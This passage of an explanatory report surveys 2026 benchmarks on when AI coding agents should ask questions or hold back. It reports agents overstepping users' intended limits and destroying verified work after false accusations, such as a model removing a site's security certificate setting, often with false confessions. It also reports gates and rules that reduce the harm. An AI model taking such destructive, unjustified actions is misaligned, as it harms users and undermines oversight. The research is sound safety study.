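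Other tests have found agents that go ahead even when asking would have been easy. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), experimenters corrupted part of the task but gave the agent the full version if it asked about the missing requirement. Some agents chose a box without asking for the sorting rule that determined which box was right. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that agents built on different models overstepped the user's intended limits when the instructions for running software systems were vague.

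### Holding back when the evidence says to

An agent can recognise a good reason to leave something alone and change it anyway. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this by confronting agents with false accusations. Its September 2026 benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, has 365 tasks in six domains. In some, the agent takes over correct work and a saved record of the reasons for it. In others, the agent does the work itself and checks it before being accused.

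The agent then sees a claim that this work caused a later fault, with no remedy suggested. The claim may be in a message, a file or a note in the project. The workspace contains evidence that supports the work, but the facts that would disprove the claim are in an outside system the agent can't reach. The agent should therefore keep the work and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's approved security certificate setting for a mismatch and asks the agent to sort it out. The project's history includes the ticket that approved the setting, but only the certificate provider's dashboard could show whether the leader is right. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the setting would end secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged all this but still removed the setting. Three other models kept it and asked the provider to check.

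A program measures harm by replaying a fixed set of later events and counting how many fail. For the website, these events are 60 secure connections, which all succeed if the setting is intact and all fail if the agent has removed it. Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code and counted a run as damaging if at least one event failed. The share of damaging runs ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7.

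They also sorted the runs by what the agent did before the damage. The table compares a stronger model with a weaker one.

| What the agent did | Claude Opus 5 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the work and relied on the evidence | 76.1% | 52.4% |
| Kept the work without relying fully on the evidence | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Accepted the blame but left the work intact | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Used the evidence fully, then damaged the work | 11.5% | 7.3% |
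| Accepted the blame and damaged the work | 4.2% | 27.6% |
| Damaged the work without doing either | 3.9% | 6.8% |

When Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, it had usually found the evidence first and cited it. When MiniMax M3 did so, it had usually accepted the blame. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, was the most extreme case, having accepted the blame in 95% of its damaging runs.

Claude Opus 5, the stronger model, made full use of the evidence in 88% of its runs, and MiniMax M3 did so in 61%. Each still damaged the work in about one in eight of those runs. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work after using the evidence more often overall because it used the evidence in more runs. Recognizing the evidence helps a great deal, since both models damaged the work far more often when they didn't, but in this comparison the stronger model was no less likely to do damage afterward.

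The damage rates are more reliable than the division into paths, because a program calculated the harm, while a language model judged whether the agent had accepted the blame and whether it had used the evidence. The model's judgments on these two questions matched those of human experts in 85.0% and 88.3% of the runs the experts checked.

The share of runs in which agents kept the work because of the evidence was 7 percentage points lower for work they had just checked than for inherited work. The source of the accusation also mattered. When the accusation was in the project's own notes, which agents treat as part of their instructions, the agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. On average, more of the replayed events failed when the accusation came from someone in authority than under any other kind of pressure.

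The agent software also affected the results, but the direction varied by model. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding program. MiniMax M3's rate was lower in OpenCode, at 32.7% compared with 41.7% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed.

Mao and colleagues then tried three ways of making agents hold back. The evidence rule was an instruction not to delete or reverse verified work without new evidence that the agent could check in the workspace. The irreversible-action gate, built into the agent software, blocked these changes until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The live-signal gate did the same, but only when the recent transcript looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence. The table combines the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four kinds of agent software.

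| Protection | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work | Average share of events that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Irreversible-action gate | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Live-signal gate | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The live-signal gate reduced the replayed harm by 74%. The evidence rule, which is only a few lines of instructions, reduced it by almost as much and prevented slightly more false confessions. The advantage of the gates is that they can stop an agent that has already decided to make the change.

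However, every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false, so anything that makes an agent more stubborn improves its score. In real work the certificate setting is sometimes wrong, and an agent under the evidence rule might refuse to fix it because the proof is on a dashboard it can't open. Until someone runs the same test with justified complaints, we can't tell how much useful correction these protections would prevent. The gates still allow a change if the user confirms it, but the test doesn't show how carefully a user would do so.

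CAVE-BENCH also bears on Russell's expectation that doubt will make agents cautious. The agents had evidence that conflicted with an unsupported claim, and they could ask a person about it. A robot in Russell's model would wait in this situation. The agents often did wait, but sometimes they had doubts and acted as if they had none.

### Asking a useful question

The clearest evidence that questions help comes from software projects. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but must then write the software without further help. It succeeds at a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

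Li and colleagues ran two models under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the success that GPT-5.6 Luna lost through missing information, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%, among the nine models that Li and colleagues tested with questions allowed.

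The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The tests depend on details such as the exact form of the program's inputs and outputs, which an agent can hardly guess without a client to ask. The agents also had instructions to clarify such details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked on their own. The simulated client never got tired or impatient, and a second AI model checked each reply before the agent saw it.

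An agent can ask the right question and get the right answer, but still misunderstand it and build the wrong thing. Li and colleagues questioned the agents separately about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers for 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that were initially hidden but that the client had since fully explained.

Without a strong instruction, agents ask much less. Huang and colleagues estimated how much their agents' questions could have helped, assuming that the user's reply would supply everything that was missing. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result with complete instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the limits were missing. The second gain is small because few agents asked. Those that did would have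 succeeded 64.8% of the time with complete instructions.

How often an agent asks depends partly on the software around it. In NullClaw, agents asked a question in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs. Developers may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining the model.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted to ask for clarification either asked about every request or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. They instead train models on when to ask and what to ask, with a separate reward for each. The reward for what to ask depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so a vague question gets little reward. The reward for when to ask is positive if the model asks about an ambiguous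 request and negative if it asks about a clear one.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) guards against vague questions in a different way. Each task has three to five important facts removed or obscured, and the simulated human supplies a fact only if the agent asks directly about it. The agent would learn nothing by asking "Is there anything else I should know?", although a real user might answer that question helpfully.

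*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, agents' performance often levelled off or declined as they asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew. Replies to the extra questions brought in irrelevant or unusable information, which offset whatever the agents learned. Zhang and colleagues' robot uses minimax regret to avoid such questions, but it starts with a list of what it doesn't know, which a coding agent has to work out for itself.

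### When a question is worth its cost

Microsoft advises designers to have an AI system ask, or do less, when it is uncertain about a user's goals. Whether an agent should ask, do less, or simply act depends on the downside of each option and how likely the agent is to have understood those goals.

Suppose an agent could delete a folder of old drafts. If the user doesn't need them, this saves her G minutes. If she does, it costs her L minutes. A question takes c minutes of her time, and p is the chance that she needs the drafts. If she always answers correctly, and the agent deletes the folder only when she agrees, the average values are:

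- delete without asking: (1 − p)G − pL
- ask first: (1 − p)G − c
- leave the folder alone: 0

Asking is better than deleting at once if p is above c/L, and better than leaving the folder alone if p is below 1 − c/G. If the gain is 10 minutes and asking takes 2, the agent should choose as follows:

| Loss if the agent is wrong | Delete without asking | Ask | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | p below 40% | 40% to 80% | Above 80% |
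| 60 minutes | p below 3.3% | 3.3% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 600 minutes | p below 0.3% | 0.3% to 80% | Above 80% |

A larger possible loss lowers the level of doubt at which the agent should start asking. It doesn't change the higher level at which asking stops being worthwhile, because a reliable answer prevents the loss whatever its size. If a question takes too long, asking is never best. With a possible loss of 60 minutes, the limit is about 8.6 minutes. Above that, the agent should delete the folder if p is below one in seven and otherwise leave it alone.

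The calculation can give the wrong answer if the agent misjudges p. Suppose the true chance is 10% and the possible loss is 60 minutes, so that asking is worth 7 minutes on average and deleting at once is worth 3. An agent that puts the chance at 1% will delete the folder, which leaves the user 4 minutes worse off on average than if it had asked. An agent that never considers that the user might need the drafts behaves as if p were zero, so it won't ask, however heavily it weighs mistakes.

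As with the newspapers, asking is less useful when the user answers carelessly. In the same example, asking is better than deleting without asking only if the user would catch more than a third of the agent's mistakes.

An agent's mistakes often do the most harm when it crosses a limit. A report in the wrong form wastes an afternoon, but the user can't take back a password that the agent has exposed. Agents should therefore ask about limits at a lower level of doubt than about goals. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, they asked about a missing goal more than six times as often as about a missing limit.
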